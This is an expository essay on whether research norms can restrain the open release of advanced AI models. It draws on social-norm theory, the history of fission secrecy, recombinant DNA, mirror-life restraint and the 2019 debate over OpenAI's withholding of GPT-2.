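# Can research communities make the open release of advanced AI unacceptable? Norms, holdouts and commercial pressure

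## What open release means and how a research community enforces a norm

Open release means making a research result, a piece of code or a trained AI model available to anyone, with no means of taking it back. This is normal practice in machine learning, the branch of computer science that produced today's AI systems. Researchers post their papers online for free, often with the code and sometimes with the trained model. Some of them want an exception for dangerous capabilities research. Capabilities research is work that mainly makes AI systems more capable, rather than safer or better understood. These researchers hope that colleagues will come to disapprove of anyone who releases the dangerous part, and that this disapproval will lead people to withhold, delay or decline to build things that might do harm, even where no law requires it.

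People value openness because it lets researchers build on one another's work and spreads the benefits widely (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019, *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*). Many also fear that without it, a few rich companies would control a powerful technology that nobody outside could examine. Lambert (2026), a researcher who builds open models, added in the lecture *Open Language Models* that safety research also needs open models to work on.

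People who fear open release point out that anyone can use an openly released model, including fraudsters and propagandists as well as students. A developer who discovers a dangerous use after release can do very little about it. If much more dangerous systems are coming, the field may need practice at withholding models before they arrive.

### What a developer can release, and what it can take back

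A developer can describe an idea in a talk, publish a paper that sets out the method, or release the code that implements it. It can also post the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with a big enough computer can run the model. Or it can keep the weights private and let people send the model questions through a service.

Of these, a developer can withdraw only the service. A journal can retract a paper, but readers keep their copies and remember what they read. Deleting code or weights from a website does not remove the copies on other people's machines.

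In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, arranged the options for releasing an AI system on a scale of six levels. She placed each system on the scale according to how its developer first released it.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher | Decide later |
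| Gradual or staged | Access in steps, with time between | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Stop before the next step |
| Hosted | A web page or chat window | Midjourney's image generator | Watch, limit or shut off use |
| Cloud or API | A connection for other people's programs | OpenAI's GPT-3 | Watch, limit or shut off use |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B | Set licence terms |
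| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BigScience's BLOOM | Set licence terms |

Developers lose the most control between the fourth row and the fifth. The developer of a hosted model can see what users are doing, slow them down and cut them off. A developer offering a download can try to vet people first, but Solaiman judged such vetting unreliable because researchers share files within their own circles. Restrictions can also fail quickly. Stability AI first offered a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to release the weights afterwards, but somebody leaked them after 12 days. Downloading also makes it easier for users to disable safety controls such as content filters.

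A model offered as a service also leaks information, though more slowly than an openly released one. EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, worked out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models just by querying them and scoring the answers. Attackers can also do some kinds of harm just by querying a model. A developer can later withdraw access, but can do much less about what people have already learned from it.

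Withholding the weights may also achieve less than it seems to. A developer that keeps its weights secret but publishes its code, its settings and a detailed account of training gives a well-funded rival most of what it needs to reproduce the model. Solaiman counted these replication materials among the components with a high risk of misuse. Anyone who proposes a norm of restraint therefore has to specify which components to withhold, and the proposals differ widely on this.

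"Open" is a loose term. Lambert reserves "open source" for models released with their training data and code, and calls the larger group, where the developer posts only the trained parameters, "open weights". Most of the famous free models, such as Meta's Llama and the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, are open weights. They come with licences, which are contracts about use. Some permit nearly everything, while others forbid certain uses. In its terms for the early Gemma models, Google even reserved a right to restrict use remotely, though it dropped those terms with Gemma 4. Courts have hardly tested these licences, and in any case a licence gives the developer grounds for a lawsuit but can't undo the release.

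However, release is different from practical access, as Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argued in *Beyond Release*. Someone who downloads a very large model still needs expensive hardware to run it and the skill to set it up. For a while, then, an irrevocable release may put a model within reach of companies and universities but few other people. More people will be able to run it as computing gets cheaper and firms rent out machines, and the developer cannot control when that happens.

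### What turns a rule into a norm

Many researchers have private convictions about what they ought to publish, but those convictions are not norms. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) defined norms precisely enough to show what is missing when a would-be norm fails.

Social norms apply to situations in which people's interests partly conflict but everyone could gain from cooperating. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know that it exists and applies to the situation, and prefer to follow it *on condition that* they hold two beliefs. The first, an empirical expectation, is that enough other people follow the rule. The second, a normative expectation, is that enough other people think the member ought to follow it too. Some members, but not all, also need to believe that people may punish them for breaking the rule or reward them for following it.

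This condition distinguishes social norms from moral rules and conventions. A researcher who would withhold a dangerous result whatever colleagues did or thought is following a moral rule, in Bicchieri's terms. Driving on the right is a convention, because once everyone else does it, self-interest is reason enough to do the same, whether or not anyone would disapprove. Following a social norm means giving something up, and people will do so only while they believe that others are too. A norm can therefore exist even when nobody follows it, if everyone is willing in principle but doubts that others will obey it.

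Suppose, for example, that two labs have each found the same dangerous result, and each can either hold it back or publish it. The payoffs come from Bicchieri's example of a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a situation where selfish choices leave everybody worse off. Lab A's payoff is listed first.

| | Lab B holds back | Lab B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
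| **Lab A publishes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A lab that cares only about these payoffs will publish, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other lab holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other lab publishes. Both labs therefore publish and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

Suppose both labs now accept a norm of holding back. On Bicchieri's account, a norm follower ranks the outcomes differently, from best to worst: both hold back, both publish, it publishes alone, it holds back alone. The dilemma has become an assurance game, in which each lab prefers to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will. The ranking alone does not determine how confident it must be, but for illustration, score the four outcomes 4, 3, 2 and 1, and let *p* be Lab A's estimate of the chance that Lab B holds back. Holding back then has an expected score of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), and publishing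 has 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*), so holding back is better only if *p* is above one half. Two labs that sincerely accept the norm will still publish if each thinks the other probably will.

Beliefs about other people are often wrong, too. Bicchieri cites a study of landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s. All of them said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. AI researchers may similarly underestimate how many of their colleagues favor caution. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 people with papers at the two leading machine learning conferences in September and October 2019. Of these, 59% supported "pre-publication review" for work with some chance of doing harm. Only 17% of those invited took part, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain. But even a solid majority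 produces no norm until its members learn that others agree with them.

Bicchieri's definition also ties every norm to a population. A rule can be a norm among academics in Europe but not at a company in another country, or even at one across the road. Where people can hide a breach, those who comply only for fear of punishment will stop complying. Others will avoid situations where the norm applies. Her example is the Ik, a starving people in Uganda whose customs obliged them to share food and return favours. They hunted alone and mended their roofs at night so that no one could offer to help. An AI lab can similarly avoid a norm by describing a capabilities result as safety work.

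### Sanctions, and whom they reach

Research communities have no police. They have gossip, and beyond that the power to withhold things that researchers want.

**Reputation** has the widest reach, at least among people who care what their peers think. Damage to it can outlast the offender. The sociologist Robert Merton gave the example of Henry Cavendish, the English chemist and physicist who left many of his discoveries unpublished. More than a century after Cavendish's death, the novelist Aldous Huxley called such a man "selfish and anti-social". Damage to reputation has no effect on people who release work anonymously, and little effect on a company whose customers have never heard of the dispute.

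Peer review lets referees and conference organisers withhold publication, which young researchers need for their careers. This power extends only to people who submit papers, and a company can release model weights without a referee's approval. Machine learning researchers also often post their papers online before referees see them, so a rejection punishes the researchers without containing the result.

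Through **hiring**, employers can turn down applicants with a bad reputation, and researchers can refuse to work for an employer. The second has probably mattered more in AI, because skilled people have been scarce. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, once advised researchers to "vote with their feet", as quoted in Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). In 2018, after news broke that Google was working on Project Maven, a computer vision project for the US Department of Defense, some 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest, and within about two months Google said it would not renew the contract. Individual threats to leave seem to have had some substance, since 31% of the researchers surveyed by Zhang and colleagues said they would resign, or threaten to, if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. This pressure depends on staff being hard to replace.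 It is also tiring to keep up, and two Google employees who were organising against a later project complained of "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

**Refusal to collaborate** can target a whole institution. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced that they would boycott every part of KAIST, a leading South Korean university, over its joint centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. The university soon stated that it would not work on autonomous weapons. Fifty people is a tiny fraction of the field, but a university depends on visits, joint papers and its standing abroad. A firm with its own money and staff has much less to lose from a boycott.

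It would be a mistake to read too much into these victories, because they concerned weapons, where disapproval was already strong. In the 2019 survey, 58% of respondents strongly opposed other researchers' working on lethal autonomous weapons. The campaigners were enforcing an opinion that most of their colleagues already held, whereas most of their colleagues approved of publication.

### Why openness is already the norm

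*The Normative Structure of Science* (Merton, 1942) lists four principles that scientists treat as binding. One is "communism", which means that findings belong to the community and discoverers can claim only recognition for them. Secrecy is the opposite of this norm, and Merton took the indignation it provokes as evidence that the norm is real. *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* (Heesen, 2017) summarises later surveys that support his claim. Over 90% of scientists recognise a duty to share, and a slightly smaller majority act on it.

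Scientists came to see publishing as a duty only after the first scientific journals appeared in 1665. In 1610, Galileo had announced Saturn's odd shape in an anagram, which secured his claim to the discovery without revealing it to rivals.

It is a little puzzling that ambitious scientists comply with a norm of sharing. Under the priority rule, whoever makes a discovery first gets all the credit. This gives scientists a reason to publish a discovery as soon as they have made it, but to hide every useful clue from competitors until then. Strevens (2017) argues in *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract* that selfish scientists would nonetheless all be willing to sign a contract to share everything.

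Strevens's argument depends on distinguishing a research team's chance of making the discovery at all, given enough time, from its chance of winning the race if its rival would eventually get there too. He showed that under several plausible models, sharing information raises everyone's chance of making the discovery and leaves the odds of winning such a race unchanged.

A hypothetical example shows why that is enough. Suppose two teams each have an independent 50% chance of ever succeeding, and each is equally likely to get there first if both would succeed. Each team then has a 37.5% chance of taking the credit (25% that it succeeds and the other fails, plus half of the 25% chance that both would succeed). If sharing raises each team's chance of success to 70%, its chance of taking the credit rises to 45.5% (21% plus half of 49%). Both teams gain because the chance that neither succeeds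 falls from 25% to 9%.

Each team would gain still more by reading the other's notes and hiding its own, so Strevens's argument requires a contract or a norm with the same effect. The argument also fails if sharing helps one team much more than the other. If the exchange left the first team with only a 30% chance of winning a race, its total would be 0.21 plus 0.3 × 0.49, or about 0.357. That is less than it had before, so a team that expected this would refuse to sign.

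Heesen thinks no contract is necessary. Big discoveries usually break down into smaller ones that a scientist can publish separately, and each brings some credit. In his model, scientists race through a series of stages. After finishing one, they either publish it or keep quiet and get a head start on the next. He proved that publishing every stage is the only equilibrium so long as the credit for a stage, divided by the time a scientist can expect to spend on it, never rises from one stage to the next.

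Suppose two scientists compete on a project with two equally hard stages, each worth 16 points, and one works three times as fast as the other. If both publish as they go, the faster one can expect 24 points and the slower one 8. If only the slower one keeps the first stage secret, their expected score falls to 5.75. If only the faster one does, theirs falls to 23.25. Now suppose the scientists are equally fast and the second stage, still worth 16 points, can be finished three times as fast as the first. If both publish, each can expect 16 points. If only one keeps the first stage secret, that scientist can expect 17 and the other 15. Both end up keeping the first stage secret.

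A company that earns its money by selling a finished product looks more like this second case. *To be Scientific is to be Communist* (2023), by the philosophers Liam Kofi Bright and Heesen, treats commercial research as distinct from academic research, and often worse as a source of knowledge. An article in Nautilus observed that industry can learn and profit from what academics publish, while academics often cannot learn from industry.

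How hard it would be to get AI researchers to publish less depends heavily on which account is right. If scientists share because they expect it of one another, as Strevens's account has it, a change in expectations could change what they do. Restraint is harder on Heesen's account, in which scientists share because publishing earns them credit, since disapproval of publishing would have to outweigh that credit. His account seems likelier for ordinary papers, where a scientist who holds back a result may see someone else get the credit for it.

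Machine learning researchers have defended openness more energetically than most scientists. In 2001 the editorial board of the subscription journal *Machine Learning* resigned and founded a free replacement, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which became the field's most prestigious journal. In 2018 the publisher Springer Nature announced *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which would charge its readers. On a Saturday at the end of April, Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University posted an online petition whose signers promised not to submit papers to the journal, review for it or edit it. By Tuesday morning 2,160 people had signed, according to Retraction Watch's *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (2018). By mid-May about 3,000 had, according to a *Science* report quoted by Price (2018) in *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal*. The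 petition also rejected journals that charge authors. *AI boffins rebel against closed-access academic journal* (2018) cited sources who said that 23 DeepMind researchers had signed; DeepMind let them choose where to publish.

The boycott had almost every element of Bicchieri's definition. The signatories knew the rule, and the growing public list showed each of them how many others would follow it and expected them to do the same. Hardly anyone gave up anything by signing, because the field already had plenty of free and respected places to publish. The boycott still failed in its stated aim of preventing the journal, which opened in January 2019 as planned. The publisher had said it wanted to connect different fields, and people in other fields had not signed Dietterich's pledge.

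A reader commenting under the Retraction Watch article pointed out that some of the signatories worked for Google or Amazon, and that companies like these keep a good deal of research private without anyone organising a boycott. The norm seems to have covered what researchers do with papers they have decided to publish, and to have applied less to research their employers don't release.

The norm of openness remains strong within those limits. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) found that over 90% of the researchers it surveyed wanted at least some openness in reviewing, though only about 27% would make every rejected manuscript public. A norm of restraint therefore has to displace one that people already hold, and for a time the first to follow it will be breaking the old one. Colleagues may think them secretive or self-important. There is also no standard procedure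 for managing such a change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) cites work arguing that nobody can simply amend a norm the way a legislature amends a law, although norms sometimes collapse quickly, as the one that let people smoke in company without asking did.

But the old norm is stronger for some research outputs than for others. In the 2019 survey, 84% of researchers said that authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, while only 22% said the same of the trained model. A norm of restraint therefore had the least to displace for trained models, whose release is hardest to undo. The survey was conducted before companies began giving away dozens of large language models.

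## Physicists and biologists who agreed to hold back

Scientists in other fields have tried to suspend the norm of openness for work they thought dangerous. Physicists tried it with nuclear fission in 1939, and biologists with gene splicing in 1974. Since 2024, another group of biologists has been trying to stop anyone from creating "mirror" bacteria, which do not exist yet.

### Nuclear fission, 1939–1940

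In January 1939 physicists learned that a uranium nucleus can split in two when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough new neutrons to split more nuclei, this would cause a chain reaction that might run a power station or set off a bomb. Leo Szilard, an unemployed Hungarian refugee in New York, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he had proposed that laboratories in England, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), British physicists thought his ideas unworkable and secrecy alien to science. When Szilard took out a patent to keep some control over the work, they suspected him of wanting money.

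Szilard now took his worry to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi considered a chain reaction unlikely and wanted to play the possibility down, while Szilard wanted to assume it would happen and take precautions.

The next step was to find out whether fission released neutrons, and how many. Only two groups were doing experiments that could answer this, one at Columbia and one in Paris under Frédéric Joliot-Curie. But both believed that laboratories everywhere were working on the question, which made secrecy look much harder than it was.

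Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie on 2 February that some scientists in New York might want to stop publication, and that he would send a cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris, saying that probably every nuclear physics laboratory was studying fission. He did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March the Paris group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

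The Columbia group had just found the same thing. Its members sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another refugee, Edward Teller, then argued for keeping the results secret. Fermi disliked the idea but said he would accept the majority's wish, and he asked the journal to delay printing. When he saw the French paper, he concluded there was no secret left. Szilard disagreed because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible.

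On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a full proposal. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Niels Bohr, the most eminent nuclear theorist of the time, agreed despite his doubts. A group in Washington working on fission also agreed, and two leading British physicists promised their support.

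Joliot-Curie refused, and cabled that his opinion was "to publish now". The US government's official history of the bomb project, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributed this to a single American letter that had already been published. Weart drew on the French team's recollections and found several more reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists. He and his colleagues also wanted money to develop nuclear power, and feared they would not get it if someone else published first. They expected private copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were promoting.

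The last of these doubts is the one that matters in an assurance game, and Joliot-Curie had good reason for it. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have made the plan more believable, but neither had written to support it. Because any one laboratory could reveal the result to everybody, a single refusal could defeat the plan, a problem philosophers now call the unilateralist's curse. After Joliot-Curie refused, Columbia released its papers too.

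The Paris group's next paper appeared on 22 April and put the number of neutrons per fission at between three and four (the true figure is about 2.5). Many physicists now took chain reactions seriously. German scientists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office, and in Britain George Thomson decided to warn his government. Official research followed in both countries. Weart judges that Szilard came "within an inch of success". That seems right about getting people to agree, but it is more doubtful that they could have kept the secret for long, because fission itself was already public and Germany and the Soviet Union had capable physicists.

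#### Graphite and the review committee

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but those in the United States mostly carried on. Szilard withheld his paper on how a reactor would work and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. He also suggested that the government's new uranium committee compensate young physicists financially for giving up the chance to make a name for themselves. The committee did nothing about secrecy. At its April 1940 meeting, a visiting admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

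That spring Fermi and Anderson measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and graphite, a form of carbon, seemed the only feasible one. They found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but he kept it secret after George Pegram, the senior physicist who looked after the Columbia group, also asked him to.

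In Germany, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen later measured the same quantity and got it wrong, probably because their graphite contained impurities such as boron. German scientists gave up on graphite and tried to build a reactor with heavy water, but they never had enough of it. A team in Britain made a similar mistake but could check its figure against Fermi's, which the Germans had never seen.

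Weart says only that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The historian Mark Walker and others who later studied the German programme give Bothe's mistake less weight. German officials had heard that purer graphite might work but thought it too expensive to make, and by early 1942 the army had concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to matter. The secrecy probably kept a useful correction from the Germans, but there is no good evidence that it stopped them from building a bomb.

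Persuading people one at a time also left gaps. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element, now known as plutonium, that would itself undergo fission. Turner agreed to delay publication. A few weeks later Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley published the first step of the same process because they hadn't noticed that their work had anything to do with fission.

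Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, found a better method that spring. Through the National Research Council, an arm of the US National Academy of Sciences, he asked journal editors to send him any uranium papers they were unsure about printing. He circulated them to a subcommittee of six and told the editors whether to print them. Authors whose papers he held back could expect eventual publication, with the original date and a note on their public spirit. Within weeks Breit's committee was controlling what American physicists published about fission. Smyth called the arrangement "purely voluntary" and congratulated the country's scientists on their "complete cooperation".

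Conditions favored Breit more than they had favored Szilard in 1939. Nearly every important American physics paper went through one journal, so a few editors could stop publication without winning over every laboratory. Authors also kept their claim to the discovery, and if Heesen is right about why scientists share, this removed much of their reason to publish. Szilard's plan had offered this too, but only to people who trusted the other laboratories. German troops were also overrunning France by then, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier.

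The committee had little left to do after physicists went into war research and stopped submitting papers. By then the government had taken over. *Fermi at Los Alamos and the early Britain's way to nuclear energy* (Esposito, 2008) quotes Fermi's recollection that "secrecy became compulsory" once the government became interested in a bomb.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1982

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA cut from different organisms. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford University and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, showed that bacteria would copy such DNA as they multiplied. The method was cheap, and any good molecular biology laboratory could soon use it. Paul Berg, also at Stanford, had already put off an experiment that might have led to human gut bacteria carrying DNA from a monkey virus. The virus could cause tumours in rodents, and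 other biologists had asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in *Science*. They asked scientists worldwide to defer experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and experiments that would splice in DNA from animal viruses. They also called for an international meeting and guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research.

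The letter had no legal force, but no laboratory is known to have broken the moratorium. It was fairly easy to keep because the signatories were leaders of the field who were giving up their own experiments, the letter named the experiments it meant, and everyone knew that a meeting within a year would reconsider the matter. Waiting would delay a scientist and any rivals by a few months.

About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They decided that most experiments could go ahead with precautions that matched the risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They agreed to keep deferring a few of the most dangerous experiments. Lawyers at the meeting had warned them that they might be liable for accidents, which probably made agreement easier.

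James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter but then turned against the effort. He complained that his colleagues were delaying research because of "unknown and unquantifiable dangers", as Zadeh recounts in *The Doomsday Organism*, and later said he would rather eat the modified bacteria than be licked by a neighbour's dog. Other critics thought the scientists had been too lenient with themselves. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended some of the work at Harvard and MIT in 1976 and then passed its own ordinance.

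The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of laboratory containment, banned some experiments and limited cultures to ten litres. They bound institutions that took NIH money, and other federal agencies soon applied them to their own grants. An institution that broke the rules could lose its funding. But in 1977 it came out that researchers in San Francisco, who were racing to clone the gene for rat insulin, had used a carrier molecule before the NIH had certified it.

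Companies that took no federal money did not have to follow the guidelines. Boyer, who had signed the 1974 letter, co-founded Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, two months before the guidelines came out. Most companies said they would comply anyway, and they seem largely to have done so. But they objected to the ten-litre limit, which was too low for manufacturing, and to describing secret processes to a public committee. The NIH allowed exceptions to the limit, and in 1980 it set up a voluntary scheme for companies to register projects with some protection for trade secrets.

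This looks more like self-interest than self-restraint. Congress was considering bills that would have made the rules binding on everyone, and companies could hope to avoid such a law by following the rules voluntarily. They would also need government approval to sell their drugs. And compliance was not always a heavy burden. In the race to make human insulin in bacteria, a Harvard team working with natural human DNA needed the strictest level of containment, so its members flew to a British military laboratory at Porton Down in 1978 to do the work. Genentech and its partners made human insulin first, using a gene built from chemicals, which the guidelines treated more leniently.

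The bills failed, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines repeatedly from late 1978 onwards as evidence accumulated that the experiments were safer than people had feared. Most of the restrictions had gone by the time insulin from modified bacteria went on sale in 1982. Because the rules got looser as the money at stake grew, nobody found out whether companies would have kept to a voluntary rule that blocked a valuable product for years.

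### Mirror life, 2019–2026

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of hands. Living things use almost only right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of all these molecules. In theory it would function like an ordinary bacterium, but the immune systems, viruses and predators that limit bacteria might fail to recognise it or break it down.

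In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded about $4 million to a team that wanted to build mirror cells. One member of the team was Kate Adamala, a biochemist at the University of Minnesota. On 12 December 2024 she and 37 other scientists published an article in *Science* and a 299-page technical report, arguing that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed them to be safe. Creating mirror bacteria had once been a long-term goal for several of the 38, according to the J. Craig Venter Institute, where some of them worked. Adamala told Zadeh that nobody had ordered her to stop and that her change of mind was "very gradual".

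*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026) confirmed in November 2026 that nobody had made a mirror bacterium. No group could make one today, and none is known to be trying. Most estimates put the first one 10 to 30 years away. Biologists can make some mirror molecules, but they lack many of the parts for a mirror cell and do not know how to assemble even an ordinary cell from scratch.

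Some scientists think the danger is exaggerated. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas argues that a mirror organism would do badly in a world full of competitors and food it could not digest. Supporters of the warning reply that some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and that some bacteria live on simple chemicals such as carbon dioxide. Even slow-growing mirror bacteria might spread if almost nothing killed them. David Perrin of the University of British Columbia doubts that they would evade immune systems. He told BBC Science Focus (*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, 2026) that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should still work. Early computer simulations suggest instead that few existing antibiotics would be effective. The immune question is more open, and biologists could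 test it on mirror molecules without building anything close to a cell.

#### What funders and scientific bodies have done

By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call for governance to prevent the creation of mirror life. Several US funders have said they will not pay for attempts to create it; ECOticias, a news site, names the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called for clear red lines. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, as a step towards government action.

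Most of these measures are recommendations. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reported that the British government's research funder merely added mirror biology to its list of topics with potential for misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert quoted there, was disappointed that the major scientific bodies had not declared a moratorium even on research that leads directly to mirror life. He thought such a moratorium was "a simple ask".

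#### Whether the lack of a market helped

Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote the report, runs a company that works with mirror molecules. He told BBC Science Focus that these molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are "not very useful, but very dangerous". Mirror molecules last longer in the body because enzymes cannot easily break them down, which makes them promising as drugs. A company can make them without making a living mirror cell, so it gives up little by promising never to make one.

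There is much less agreement about mirror ribosomes. A ribosome is the part of a cell that builds proteins, and a mirror version could produce mirror drugs far more cheaply than chemists can. It would also be a major step towards a mirror cell. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China has spent a decade working towards a mirror ribosome, and has warned against hasty bans. John Glass of the Venter Institute says that the 10-to-30-year estimates would no longer hold if Zhu succeeded. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records that some participants in a 2025 workshop suggested the mirror ribosome as a possible red line, while another thought it premature to settle on ways of reducing the risk.

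Scientists mostly agree to forgo mirror life, which has no customers, and disagree about mirror ribosomes, which might have some. This suggests that the lack of a near market made restraint easier, but the evidence is not clean. A mirror ribosome cannot reproduce or infect anyone by itself, so people would object to it less even if it had no commercial use. Distance in time also helped. Adamala and her colleagues gave up a goal that was at least ten years off, whereas Joliot-Curie was being asked to withhold a result he already had.

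### Can scientists regulate themselves?

After two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, a US advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out key details of the work. Flu researchers responded with a voluntary moratorium, which lasted from early 2012 to January 2013. Both journals had published the work in full by the time Kaiser and Moreno (2012) argued in *Dual-use research* that "self-censorship is not enough". They pointed out that there was hardly anything new about dual-use research, which can benefit the public but could also be used for harm, and they did not think society could rely on scientists alone to deal with the problem.

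History shows that scientists can restrain themselves. Biologists kept to the 1974 moratorium, American physicists accepted review by Breit's committee before their country was at war, and Adamala's team abandoned a project it had won funding for.

A better argument for Kaiser and Moreno's position is that voluntary restraint covers only the people who agree to it. Szilard could not make the physicists in Paris comply, and Breit could not have stopped a paper in a Soviet journal. Even the NIH guidelines, which were backed by funding, did not bind companies.

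Scientists may also be slow to see danger in work they want to do. A group writing in *Science* warned in 1992 that mirror organisms would have built-in immunity to attack by normal life, yet researchers were still winning grants to build mirror cells 27 years later. But public funders in the United States, China and Europe provided the money, so governments had missed the warning too.

Governments have not always been willing to act when scientists asked them to. Szilard spent months trying to get the uranium committee to take up secrecy. The US government did stop funding some experiments on potential pandemic viruses from 2014 to 2017, but a batch of papers appeared as soon as the pause ended. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told Zadeh that work seemed to have "continued in the background".

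Lentzos thinks that a halt to mirror life research needs "something with teeth", and that funders and academic publishers are best placed to provide it because scientists cannot build careers without them. Breit worked through publishers and the NIH used its funding, and both got most of the people they could reach to comply. Neither method would stop a drug company that paid for its own mirror ribosome and did not want to publish.

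## GPT-2: one lab withholds a language model in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit research lab in San Francisco, announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to release it in full. A language model predicts the next word of a text, and it can write by doing this repeatedly. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and liked. The model produced a coherent nine-paragraph news story when given two sentences about unicorns living in the Andes.

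The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would withhold these weights, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. It did publish a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model.

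OpenAI did not expect to keep GPT-2 to itself for long, because it knew that some other researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to gain time for discussion. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It thought that AI researchers would eventually need norms about what to publish and that a real case would help them work these out, and researchers began arguing about the decision the day it was announced.

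### Objections from other researchers

Many of OpenAI's colleagues treated its decision as a breach of the norm of openness. Academic language researchers reacted mostly negatively, according to *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). They said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI could only be withholding it to get attention.

Packt Hub, a technology news site, collected some of the tweets about OpenAI's decision. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning professor at Caltech, told OpenAI that it was doing the "opposite of open", spreading fear and making the work impossible to reproduce. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech called the announcement a "win-win-win for OpenAI", saying the lab had done good work, made it look more important by withholding it, and got to talk about saving the world. Others suggested that OpenAI rename itself "ClosedAI".

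CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recalled at the end of the year that people who worked on AI policy had mostly approved. They were glad that somebody had started on publication norms, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky. The two groups disagreed partly because most of the researchers were asking whether GPT-2 was dangerous enough to withhold, while the policy people were asking whether withholding it was good practice for a model that might be.

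The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, made the most careful case against OpenAI. It objected that OpenAI had published only a list of general risks, without a rigorous assessment, and had shown the full model to a few journalists while refusing it to academics who could have studied the dangers. Some of the press coverage that followed was about a robot apocalypse. The EFF did not insist that OpenAI should have released everything.

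EFF also defended open publication as a check on companies. Private labs already have commercial reasons to hide their data and code, and the expectation that everyone will publish discourages them from doing so. EFF argued that if a respected lab could withhold a model by citing safety, large companies might decide that secrecy was acceptable and publish less. It asked OpenAI to at least give academics full access.

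OpenAI had called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security for telling a program's maker about a flaw and waiting for a repair before publishing. EFF pointed out that no company could repair the public's willingness to believe fake text, and that OpenAI had set no date for publication. This objection was correct in February, when OpenAI had promised only to discuss the matter again in six months.

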